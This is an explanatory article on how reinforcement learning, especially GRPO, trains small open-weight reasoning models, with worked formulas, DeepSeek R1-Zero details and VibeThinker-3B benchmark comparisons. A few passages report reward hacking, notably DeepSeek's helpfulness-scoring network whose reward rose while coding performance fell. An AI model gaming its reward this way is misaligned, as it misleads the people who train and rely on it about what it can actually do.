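# Reinforcement learning, small open-weight models and earlier predictions of AI limits

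## What is a small open-weight reasoning model, and what counts as reasoning better?

A small open-weight reasoning model is a language model that fits on one consumer graphics card, can be downloaded by anyone, and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Hardly any existed before 2025. By the end of 2026 people were running such models on laptops, and the best of them solved competition problems in mathematics and programming that only the largest systems had managed a year or two before. Reinforcement learning, the usual explanation, accounts for at most part of these gains. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards the attempts that succeed. But developers change several things at once when they build these models, and a score can rise without any improvement in reasoning.

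### How developers build one

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The adjustable numbers it uses to compute the probabilities are called parameters, or weights, and a "3B" model has three billion of them. During pre-training, developers run the network over a very large amount of text and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or check its work.

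Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model a question, such as 17 × 24, with a finished answer, perhaps "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408", and adjust the parameters until the model tends to produce that text. Distillation usually works the same way, except that another, typically stronger model, called the teacher, writes the answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts without being given a worked answer, a program compares each final number with 408, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This kind of automatic check is called a verifiable reward. It suits arithmetic and computer programs, which can be run against test cases, but no comparable check exists for an essay.

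Post-training can change a model substantially without adding parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro from the earlier Kimi K3 by further post-training, including RL across hundreds of subject areas. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the score on the company's internal test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

The intermediate steps in the multiplication example form a chain of thought. They help because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once can do very little computation first. Each written step adds more computation, and later steps can use its result. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, defines reasoning in language models as producing intermediate steps before a final answer. This definition is useful because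 it describes something anyone can observe and leaves open whether the steps are any good.

### How small is small?

There is no standard boundary between small and large language models, as *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, notes. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on models inside a phone app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters. So do Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *VibeThinker-3B*, a report on one of the strongest models of that size. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public administration, sets the limit at about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs on common consumer devices, without giving a number, because a model considered small today may be considered large in the future.

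The device test is the most practical of these because home users run out of memory first. At one byte per parameter, a 70B model needs about 70 gigabytes, which *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) places far beyond typical consumer devices. Developers can store each parameter in half a byte with some loss of precision. A 32B model then takes about 16 gigabytes plus working space, which fits on a good consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Here, "small" therefore means about 32 billion parameters or fewer in total. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also sorts open models by whether they run on a consumer graphics card.

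The words "in total" matter because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks and use only a few of them for any given token. The total parameter count determines how much memory such a model needs, while the much lower active count largely determines its speed. For example, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. It has 26.4 billion parameters in total and 3.4 billion active, and it occupies about 20 gigabytes, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). It also runs its middle layers three times per token, which raises the computation per token to the equivalent of 5.4 billion parameters without using more memory. The company found that this looping improved reasoning but not recall of facts, which depends mostly on the total count.

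Product names are a poor guide to a model's size. Two weeks before the Mini, the same company, Thinking Machines, introduced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Its predecessor, Inkling-Small, had 276 billion and was called small by comparison with a sibling of 975 billion (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Neither is practical to run on an ordinary home computer.

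| Model | Announced | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Small in the sense used here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 | 37 | No |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 276 | 12 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | No |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 594 | 17 | No |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4 | 3.4 | Yes |

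A model of any size is open-weight if its developer has published its parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it and train it further. Developers can publish the weights after they start offering the model. The company behind Inkling 2 Small first offered it through its own service with the weights closed, and planned to release them a week later, after safety testing.

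The strongest open-weight models are among the largest models whose size is publicly known. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field and was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Headlines about open models "catching up" usually concern models this large, so they aren't evidence of what models small enough to run on a laptop can do.

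### From o1 to the laptop

The current line of reasoning models began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI credited the model's results to large-scale RL on its chain of thought. Accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and with more time spent on each question. On a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the raw chains of thought. Progress among the most capable models has sped up since then. On Epoch AI's index of these models, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

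In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and described its method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the researchers skipped SFT and applied RL directly to a base model. They used GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. Accuracy on the same 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself with a combination of RL and rounds of SFT.

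R1 was far too big for a home computer, but DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from it, which became the first widely used small reasoning models. R1 had learned to reason through RL. As Raschka explains, DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs, with no RL for the reasoning part. The 32B version still beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

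Others soon applied RL to the distilled models as well. According to Raschka, one team trained the 1.5B version on 7,000 examples for $42 of computing, and the model then outscored o1-preview on the 2024 exam. Another team warned that such gains are not always statistically significant.

By November 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo had a 1.5B model, VibeThinker-1.5B, that scored 74.4 on the 2025 edition of the exam, where a 3B rival scored 26.9. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents the result as a challenge to the belief that size determines reasoning ability. VibeThinker's 3B successor followed in June 2026. Inkling 2 Mini, the newest of the group, also depended heavily on a teacher model. According to Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026), the developers cut two-thirds of the network's expert blocks during training and then retrained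 it on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model. Artificial Analysis tested it independently and found it level with Qwen3.8 27B, a small Chinese model, at about a sixth of the cost per task (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026).

### The tests that recur

Nearly every claim about these models is based on a few tests. The one in the previous paragraphs is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking easy. There are two exams a year with 15 problems each, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points of a model's score for that year, and small differences between models mean little.

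GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard even for an educated person with a search engine, and they test knowledge as much as reasoning. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to take the test and found that o1 outscored them, but cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

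LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, and a submitted program passes only if it gives the right output on test cases. New problems are added over time and each has a date, so testers can compare models using only problems published after the models' training data ends. This guards against contamination, which occurs when test problems or their answers appear in the training data.

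GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Both were standard measures in the early 2020s, but by September 2024 OpenAI considered them useless for telling the leading models apart, and its o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH. Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) recount in *RIMO* that researchers turned to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad because models were scoring so high on the two sets.

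IMO-AnswerBench, which belongs to that later generation, has 400 olympiad-level problems with short, checkable answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that a right answer can follow from a faulty argument and that guessing is often much easier than proving. AIME and verifiable rewards based on final answers have the same weakness. A companion test of 60 proof problems gives credit only for correct and relevant steps.

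### Three meanings of "better"

When a developer announces that a model has become better at reasoning, the evidence is nearly always that it answers correctly more often. Developers publish pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for every release. The tests behind it may be contaminated or too short, and scores also depend on the test conditions. On AIME 2024, the same o1 model scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. Using more computation per question is called test-time scaling, and a fair comparison of two models has to give both the same amount.

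A stronger claim is that the model now solves problems that used to be out of its reach. Here pass@1 misleads. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt usually fails, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 99.4% of the time. Training that raises the chance per attempt from 5% to 80% greatly improves the score, even though the model could already solve the problem. For example, OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming contests and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, picked at random from its attempts, the model would have averaged 156 points, and careful selection raised that to 213. With 10,000 submissions and no selection strategy,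 it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could write many correct programs, but not reliably. To show that training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, researchers need to sample many answers per problem both before and after training. That takes far more computation than an ordinary test, and far fewer people do it.

Reasoning better can also mean coping with unfamiliar kinds of task, but evidence for that is scarcest. Xu and colleagues entered VibeThinker-3B's programs in LeetCode programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, and the site accepted 96.1% of them. The problems were new, which is good evidence that the model had not memorised the answers, but its developers had trained it extensively on that kind of task. Results are weaker outside such heavily trained areas. VibeThinker-3B lags larger models on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek's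 researchers found R1-Zero limited at writing and open-ended questions.

These distinctions matter for judging older predictions. Some researchers expected hard reasoning to keep requiring very large models. Critics of language models expected models of any size to keep failing at reasoning and at common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of objects, space, time and people, and the ability to use it unprompted. A high AIME score from a small model is strong evidence against the prediction about size, weaker evidence against the one about reasoning, and almost no evidence against the one about common sense, because mathematics exams don't measure it.

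## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to reason?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so the model can learn only from answers it already writes at least occasionally. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a good method to study because it is relatively simple. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7B mathematics model, introduced GRPO almost a year before R1.

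### One training step

The training program gives the model a question and has it write a group of answers, say eight. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A checker then gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose two of the eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

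right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The program now adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the two right answers become more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones less probable. Each right answer counts three times as much as each wrong one because right answers were rarer. If six of the eight had been right, the advantages would have been +0.58 and −1.73, and each wrong answer would have counted more. The program scores each answer relative to the model's current performance on that question.

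Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A right answer may contain a false start or a pointless remark, and the update reinforces those along with the useful steps. This averages out only over many answers, because steps that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones gain probability overall.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which DeepSeek derived GRPO, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO's main attraction is that it uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids the memory and computation the second network needs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO on the MATH problems at PPO's usual settings, but came close after careful tuning.

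### The formula

For each question, GRPO adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, which the program averages over all the questions in a batch:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Number of answers in the group (8 in the example) |
| i, t | Which answer, and which token within it |
| Lᵢ | Length of answer i in tokens; dividing by it stops long answers from counting for more |
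| Σ | Sum over all answers, or over all tokens of an answer |
| Aᵢ | Advantage of answer i: (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards, where rᵢ is the reward for answer i |
| ρᵢₜ | Probability of the token under the model as it is now, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer |
| clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) | ρ itself, or the nearer limit if ρ lies outside the two limits |
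| ε | Width of the allowed change |
| min | The smaller of the two values |
| Dᵢₜ | Penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model: x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability now |
| β | Weight of that penalty |

Clipping limits how much the model changes in response to one set of answers. Raschka explains it with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, which correspond to ε = 0.2. If a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it, then as training raises that probability to 0.60, ρ reaches 1.2 and the first term grows from 1.73 to 2.08. The term stays at 2.08 if the probability rises further, so the token stops pushing the parameters in that direction. A token in a wrong answer that also started at 0.50 stops pushing the parameters once its probability falls to 0.40.

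Clipping matters because the model changes between writing the answers and learning from them. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the parameters after each batch, so by the last batch the model was slightly different from the one that had written the answers. DeepSeek used a loose limit in the first RL stage for R1 itself, setting ε to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping takes effect. It found that a tighter limit discarded the signal from too many tokens, while a looser one risked unstable training.

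The drift penalty is zero when the model matches its reference copy and grows as they diverge. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 for the 7B mathematics model and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and replaced R1-Zero's reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. This let R1-Zero move far from its starting point in small stages. Other developers have since changed the recipe further, including Sina Weibo for VibeThinker-3B.

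### Questions that teach the model nothing

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. If all eight are right, every reward is 1 and so is the mean. Either way each answer's reward equals the group average, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on the parameters except through the drift penalty. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.)

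*DAPO*, a widely used variant of GRPO, keeps only groups of answers to the same question that include at least one right and one wrong answer, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts the same rule. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they dropped from each batch any group whose answers were all right or all wrong. Results also improved when they permanently removed any question that the model had come to solve at least 90% of the time.

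Questions that are too hard are a bigger problem than easy ones, because the model may never produce a right answer. The pass@k formula gives the probability that a group of attempts contains at least one right answer. If the model has a 3.5% chance of solving a question on each attempt, that probability is about 43% for a group of 16. If the chance is 0.5%, it is about 8%, and if the chance is zero, a larger group doesn't help.

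In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial task in which the model earned a reward only if it produced one particular line of film dialogue. A 7B model that started with about a 3.5% chance of writing the line showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A 1.7B model that started with about a 0.5% chance never learned it. RL also failed on a model that the researchers had first trained to avoid the line.

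Clay and colleagues removed the obstacle by also giving partial credit. They rewarded the model for getting closer to the target line and, on an AIME problem, for reaching any of five intermediate results. RL could then teach behaviour that the model had almost never produced before. But they could write such a reward because they were working on a single problem whose solution they knew in detail, and doing the same for tens of thousands of problems is much harder. *CoScale-RL* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model on more worked solutions to the problems it can't solve, and uses those problems in RL only once the model sometimes solves them.

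A small model starts with a lower chance of success on hard questions than a larger one, so more of its training set produces no signal. This helps explain why developers of small models so often begin with distillation from a teacher, which raises the chance of success before RL begins.

### Why mathematics and code came first

GRPO can use rewards from different sources. For the 7B model of 2024, DeepSeek used a reward model, a second neural network trained to score answers. RL on questions related to GSM8K and MATH raised the 7B model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7% and its GSM8K score from 82.9% to 88.2%. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek switched to fixed rules that gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to placing the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers.

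DeepSeek at first avoided using a neural network to score answers because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to collect the reward without doing what the designers wanted. A scoring network misjudges some answers, and RL makes any answer that exploits those errors more common. When DeepSeek trained a model with a network that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek later needed such networks to make R1 a pleasant assistant, but it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage.

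Checking a numerical answer or a program takes little computation and gives the same result every time, and school contests and programming sites had already produced many problems that could be checked this way. DeepSeek's training set for R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 faulty programs to repair. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

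Even these checks can accept wrong answers, since a faulty program can pass weak tests. When DeepSeek gathered contest problems for R1's supervised examples, the original tests were not public, so it had a model write new ones. It kept only tests that known correct programs passed, and among those it chose the ones that caught known faulty programs. Multiple-choice questions are a weaker check because a model can guess the right answer. R1's training included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. If a model guesses blindly among four options, two guesses in eight will be right on average. Those two would get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, as in the worked example. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. That error averages out only if the reasoning was unrelated to the result.

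Developers are now extending checkable tasks to office work. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. They report that mathematics and coding came first, and that tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets are now growing fast. Reward hacking remains one of the interviewees' main worries.

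### R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known test of how well reinforcement learning works without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek started from its 671B base model and used a short template that called for reasoning followed by an answer, with no instructions on how to reason. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

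A majority vote over several answers raised R1-Zero's final AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7%. On MATH problems, accuracy at the easier levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. This fits GRPO, in which questions the model always solves stop contributing to training.

The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer attempts succeeded more often, so training favoured them. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many by the end as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length jumped. Part of the late improvement therefore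 came from allowing more computation per question.

Although R1-Zero was trained without SFT, its base model had probably seen worked reasoning before RL began. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text was rich in mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It suggests that this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions from which RL could select. R1-Zero therefore shows that RL can greatly improve a strong base model without a separate set of example answers, but it provides much less evidence about what RL would do for a weak one.

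The reward also caused R1-Zero's mixed languages and poor readability, because it depended on the result and the markers but not on the prose in between. In a later experiment on a distilled 7B model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, and the mixing stopped. Mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly.

R1-Zero was also a poor general assistant. It scored 46.6 on a test of following precise instructions, against 83.3 for the finished R1. R1 was better at programming too, scoring 65.9 on LiveCodeBench against R1-Zero's 50.0. But R1 did worse on two of the hardest tests. It scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's training text ended, against R1-Zero's 88.1%, and 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, against 75.8%.

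### What more computation buys

Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips developers use to train these models), and DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000. According to Khatri and colleagues, that was 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. The share has since risen steeply. They report that OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. By early 2026, the coding company Cursor had used more computation on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model, according to a company disclosure reported in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied.

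Comparisons in GPU-hours somewhat overstate RL's share of training compute. Much of RL consists of generating answers one token at a time, which uses less of a chip's capacity than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes that RL runs at 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pre-training at 15 to 35%.

Khatri and colleagues measured what the extra computation buys. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on RL runs with an 8B model, and tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

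R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the rate that training would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the amount of computation that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In a comparison of methods, the researchers fitted a B of about 2 to their own recipe. With that value, training achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. The last doubling uses as much computation as all the training before it and adds about four percentage points of the possible gain.

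The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then extended the run to 100,000, and the success rate stayed close to the forecast. DeepSeek spent about the same number of GPU-hours on a model more than 80 times larger. The researchers estimated that with their recipe, the 8B model's success rate would level off at 61%, however long they trained it.

Some training choices raise the score at which RL levels off, while others only help the model reach it sooner. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the score at which training levelled off from 52% to 61%. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, needed only a sixth of the RL computation to overtake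 the 8B model, and it levelled off at a much higher score. This is the study's most sobering result for small models, because it means that more RL does not simply make up for their size.

The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained on the same set of about 52,000 questions several times, so some of the flattening may come from reusing them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a higher score does not necessarily mean a higher ceiling, because training may only have approached the old ceiling faster. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives the flattening from a simplified mathematical model of GRPO's training dynamics.

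Most developers never get close enough to the ceiling to measure it, so several studies from 2026 use a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in RL computation adds the same number of points. This rule describes the middle stretch of the S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two rules and found that both fit existing training runs almost perfectly. In mathematics, forecasts were dependable up to about twice the computation already used. They were less dependable in coding and planning, where training is noisier.

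The number of points each tenfold increase adds depends on the model's training before RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control everything the model had seen. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training scored higher after RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the training budget to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The researchers found the same link between pre-training and RL gains in a language model trained on mathematical text, though they tested only one size, 1 billion parameters.

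Researchers disagree about how much computation it would take to continue along this curve. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared OpenAI's published results and estimated that developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL computation to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation on each answer. In his account, RL could grow so quickly because it started from almost nothing. R1-Zero would soon lose that advantage. Its RL used 3.75% as much computation as its pre-training, so one tenfold increase would bring it to 37.5% and a second to 375%. A 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much computation as pre-training the model.

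Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that when a model can solve a task by using more computation per answer, that is often the cheaper option. But it points out that the data behind the estimate are thin, that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that RL lets models solve some tasks that no amount of computation per answer could solve before. These are good reasons to treat the factor of 10,000 as a rough guide to one company's early models. The diminishing returns are better established, because Khatri and colleagues and Shen and colleagues measured them in controlled training runs of small models.

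## How well do the best small models score in mathematics and programming?

The best small models now match open models 200 times their size on AIME and come within a few points of them on harder problem sets. The strongest example is Sina Weibo's VibeThinker-3B, which averaged 94.3% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2%.

Its predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, showed how much post-training can change a small model. Sina Weibo built it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba base model from September 2024 that scored 4.3% on AIME 2025 and solved none of the LiveCodeBench problems. After post-training, the model scored 74.4% on AIME 2025 and 51.1% on LiveCodeBench. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, the post-training took about 3,900 GPU-hours and cost $7,800, while DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1. The 1.5B model beat the January 2025 version of R1 by 4.4 points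 on AIME 2025, but trailed it by 10 points on an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems. An updated R1, which DeepSeek had already released in May 2025, scored 87.5% on AIME 2025.

### How Sina Weibo trained the 3B model

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba base model with a conventional design, and worked only on post-training. They collected existing problems with trustworthy answers or program tests and rewrote these into many new ones. They had unnamed teacher models solve each new problem several times and took the most common answer as the reference. They then discarded badly posed questions, wrong solutions and anything that overlapped with the benchmarks. They kept several correct solutions to each problem so that the small model would learn more than one approach.

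SFT ran in two stages. The first made five passes over the whole collection, which also included science, general conversation and instruction following. The second made two more passes over a harder subset, which contained only worked solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to questions that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

Developers usually keep the version of a model that has the best single-attempt accuracy. During SFT, Xu and colleagues instead saved copies of the model at intervals and kept the one with the highest pass@k in each field. They then combined the parameters of these copies into one model. A model that finds many different solutions gives RL more correct solutions to learn from, even if its first attempt is often wrong.

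RL came next, in mathematics, then programming, then science. The method is GRPO with one addition, a weight that favours questions the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of right answers in a group, every advantage in that group is multiplied by

w = exp(−γD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

D measures how far p is from one half. When exactly half the answers are right, D is zero and the weight is 1. The weight falls as p approaches 0 or 1, and the constant γ sets how quickly. With γ = 0 the method is plain GRPO. The table shows the effect on groups of eight answers, with γ set to 5 for illustration.

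| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer in GRPO | Weight | Advantage after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.21 | +0.54 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.52 | +0.90 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | 0.52 | +0.30 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0.21 | +0.08 |

Plain GRPO reinforces a correct answer most strongly when all the model's other attempts at the question failed, which is also when the answer is most likely to be a lucky guess. With γ this large, the weighting reverses this pattern, and the questions that the model partly understands have the most influence. Before each stage, the researchers also removed questions that the model always or never solved.

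They changed one part of the 1.5B recipe after it failed on the 3B model. With the 1.5B model, they had first limited answers to 16,000 tokens and later raised the limit to 32,000, which saved computation and improved the results. When they tried a tight limit early in training on the 3B model, it learned to cut its reasoning short, and raising the limit later did not fully repair the damage. They suspect the tight limit did more harm to the 3B model because it entered RL with better long solutions. The final recipe set the limit at 64,000 tokens from the start.

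A second round of mathematics RL trained the model to give shorter answers. It shifted some reward from long correct answers to short ones and left wrong answers at zero. For example, three correct answers of 4,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens earn 1.16, 1.04 and 0.80 instead of 1 each. The total is still 3, so the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline does not change.

A model that goes through several kinds of training in turn can lose some of what it learned earlier. The researchers therefore generated solutions with the versions saved after the mathematics, programming and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on the correct ones. This is self-distillation, because the teachers are earlier versions of the same model. They favored correct solutions to which the student model still assigned fairly low probability, since it had the most to learn from those, but excluded the least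 probable ones, which often contained formatting errors.

The last stage used RL to train the model to follow instructions. Programs checked explicit requirements such as format or the number of items, and a reward model scored open-ended answers. Xu and colleagues did not publish tests of each stage on its own, so their results cannot show how much each stage contributed.

### The ordinary scores

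All scores below are pass@1. Xu and colleagues averaged VibeThinker-3B's scores over 64 attempts per problem on AIME, 16 on IMO-AnswerBench and 8 on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7 | 69.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 73.6 | 46.2 | 56.8 |
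| **VibeThinker-3B** | **3** | **94.3** | **76.4** | **80.2** |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not disclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 |

VibeThinker-3B scores far higher than the other small models in the table. It beats Qwen3.5-4B, the best of the others on AIME, by 10 points on that exam and by 28 on IMO-AnswerBench. Its lead over the rest is partly due to their age. Microsoft published Phi-4-reasoning-plus more than a year before VibeThinker-3B, and small models improved quickly during that year.

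VibeThinker-3B scores almost the same as the large models on AIME, where the 1.5-point gap between it and GLM-5 amounts to less than half a problem. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because it is longer and harder. VibeThinker-3B solves about 306 of its 400 problems on an average run, compared with about 313 for DeepSeek V3.2, 330 for GLM-5 and 332 for Gemini 3 Pro. That puts it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2 and clearly behind the other two. The models rank in the same order on LiveCodeBench, and VibeThinker-3B falls further behind on GPQA-Diamond.

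### How the comparison was made

Xu and colleagues ran their own model but took the rivals' scores from published reports, public leaderboards and official records. Test conditions therefore differ from row to row, and the resulting differences in score can be larger than the gaps between models. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 93.3% on AIME 2026 in the VibeThinker-3B comparison but 95.8% in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, a model card with comparison scores from July 2026. That 2.5-point difference is larger than the gap between VibeThinker-3B and GLM-5.

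Some models let the user choose how long they reason, and this setting affects scores even more. In the 1.5B comparison, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.1% on AIME 2025 at its medium setting, just below VibeThinker-1.5B's 74.4%. In the 3B comparison, it scored 91.7% at its high setting, against 91.4% for VibeThinker-3B. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that a 1.5B model had overtaken a 20B model, without seeing how the larger model scored when allowed to reason longer.

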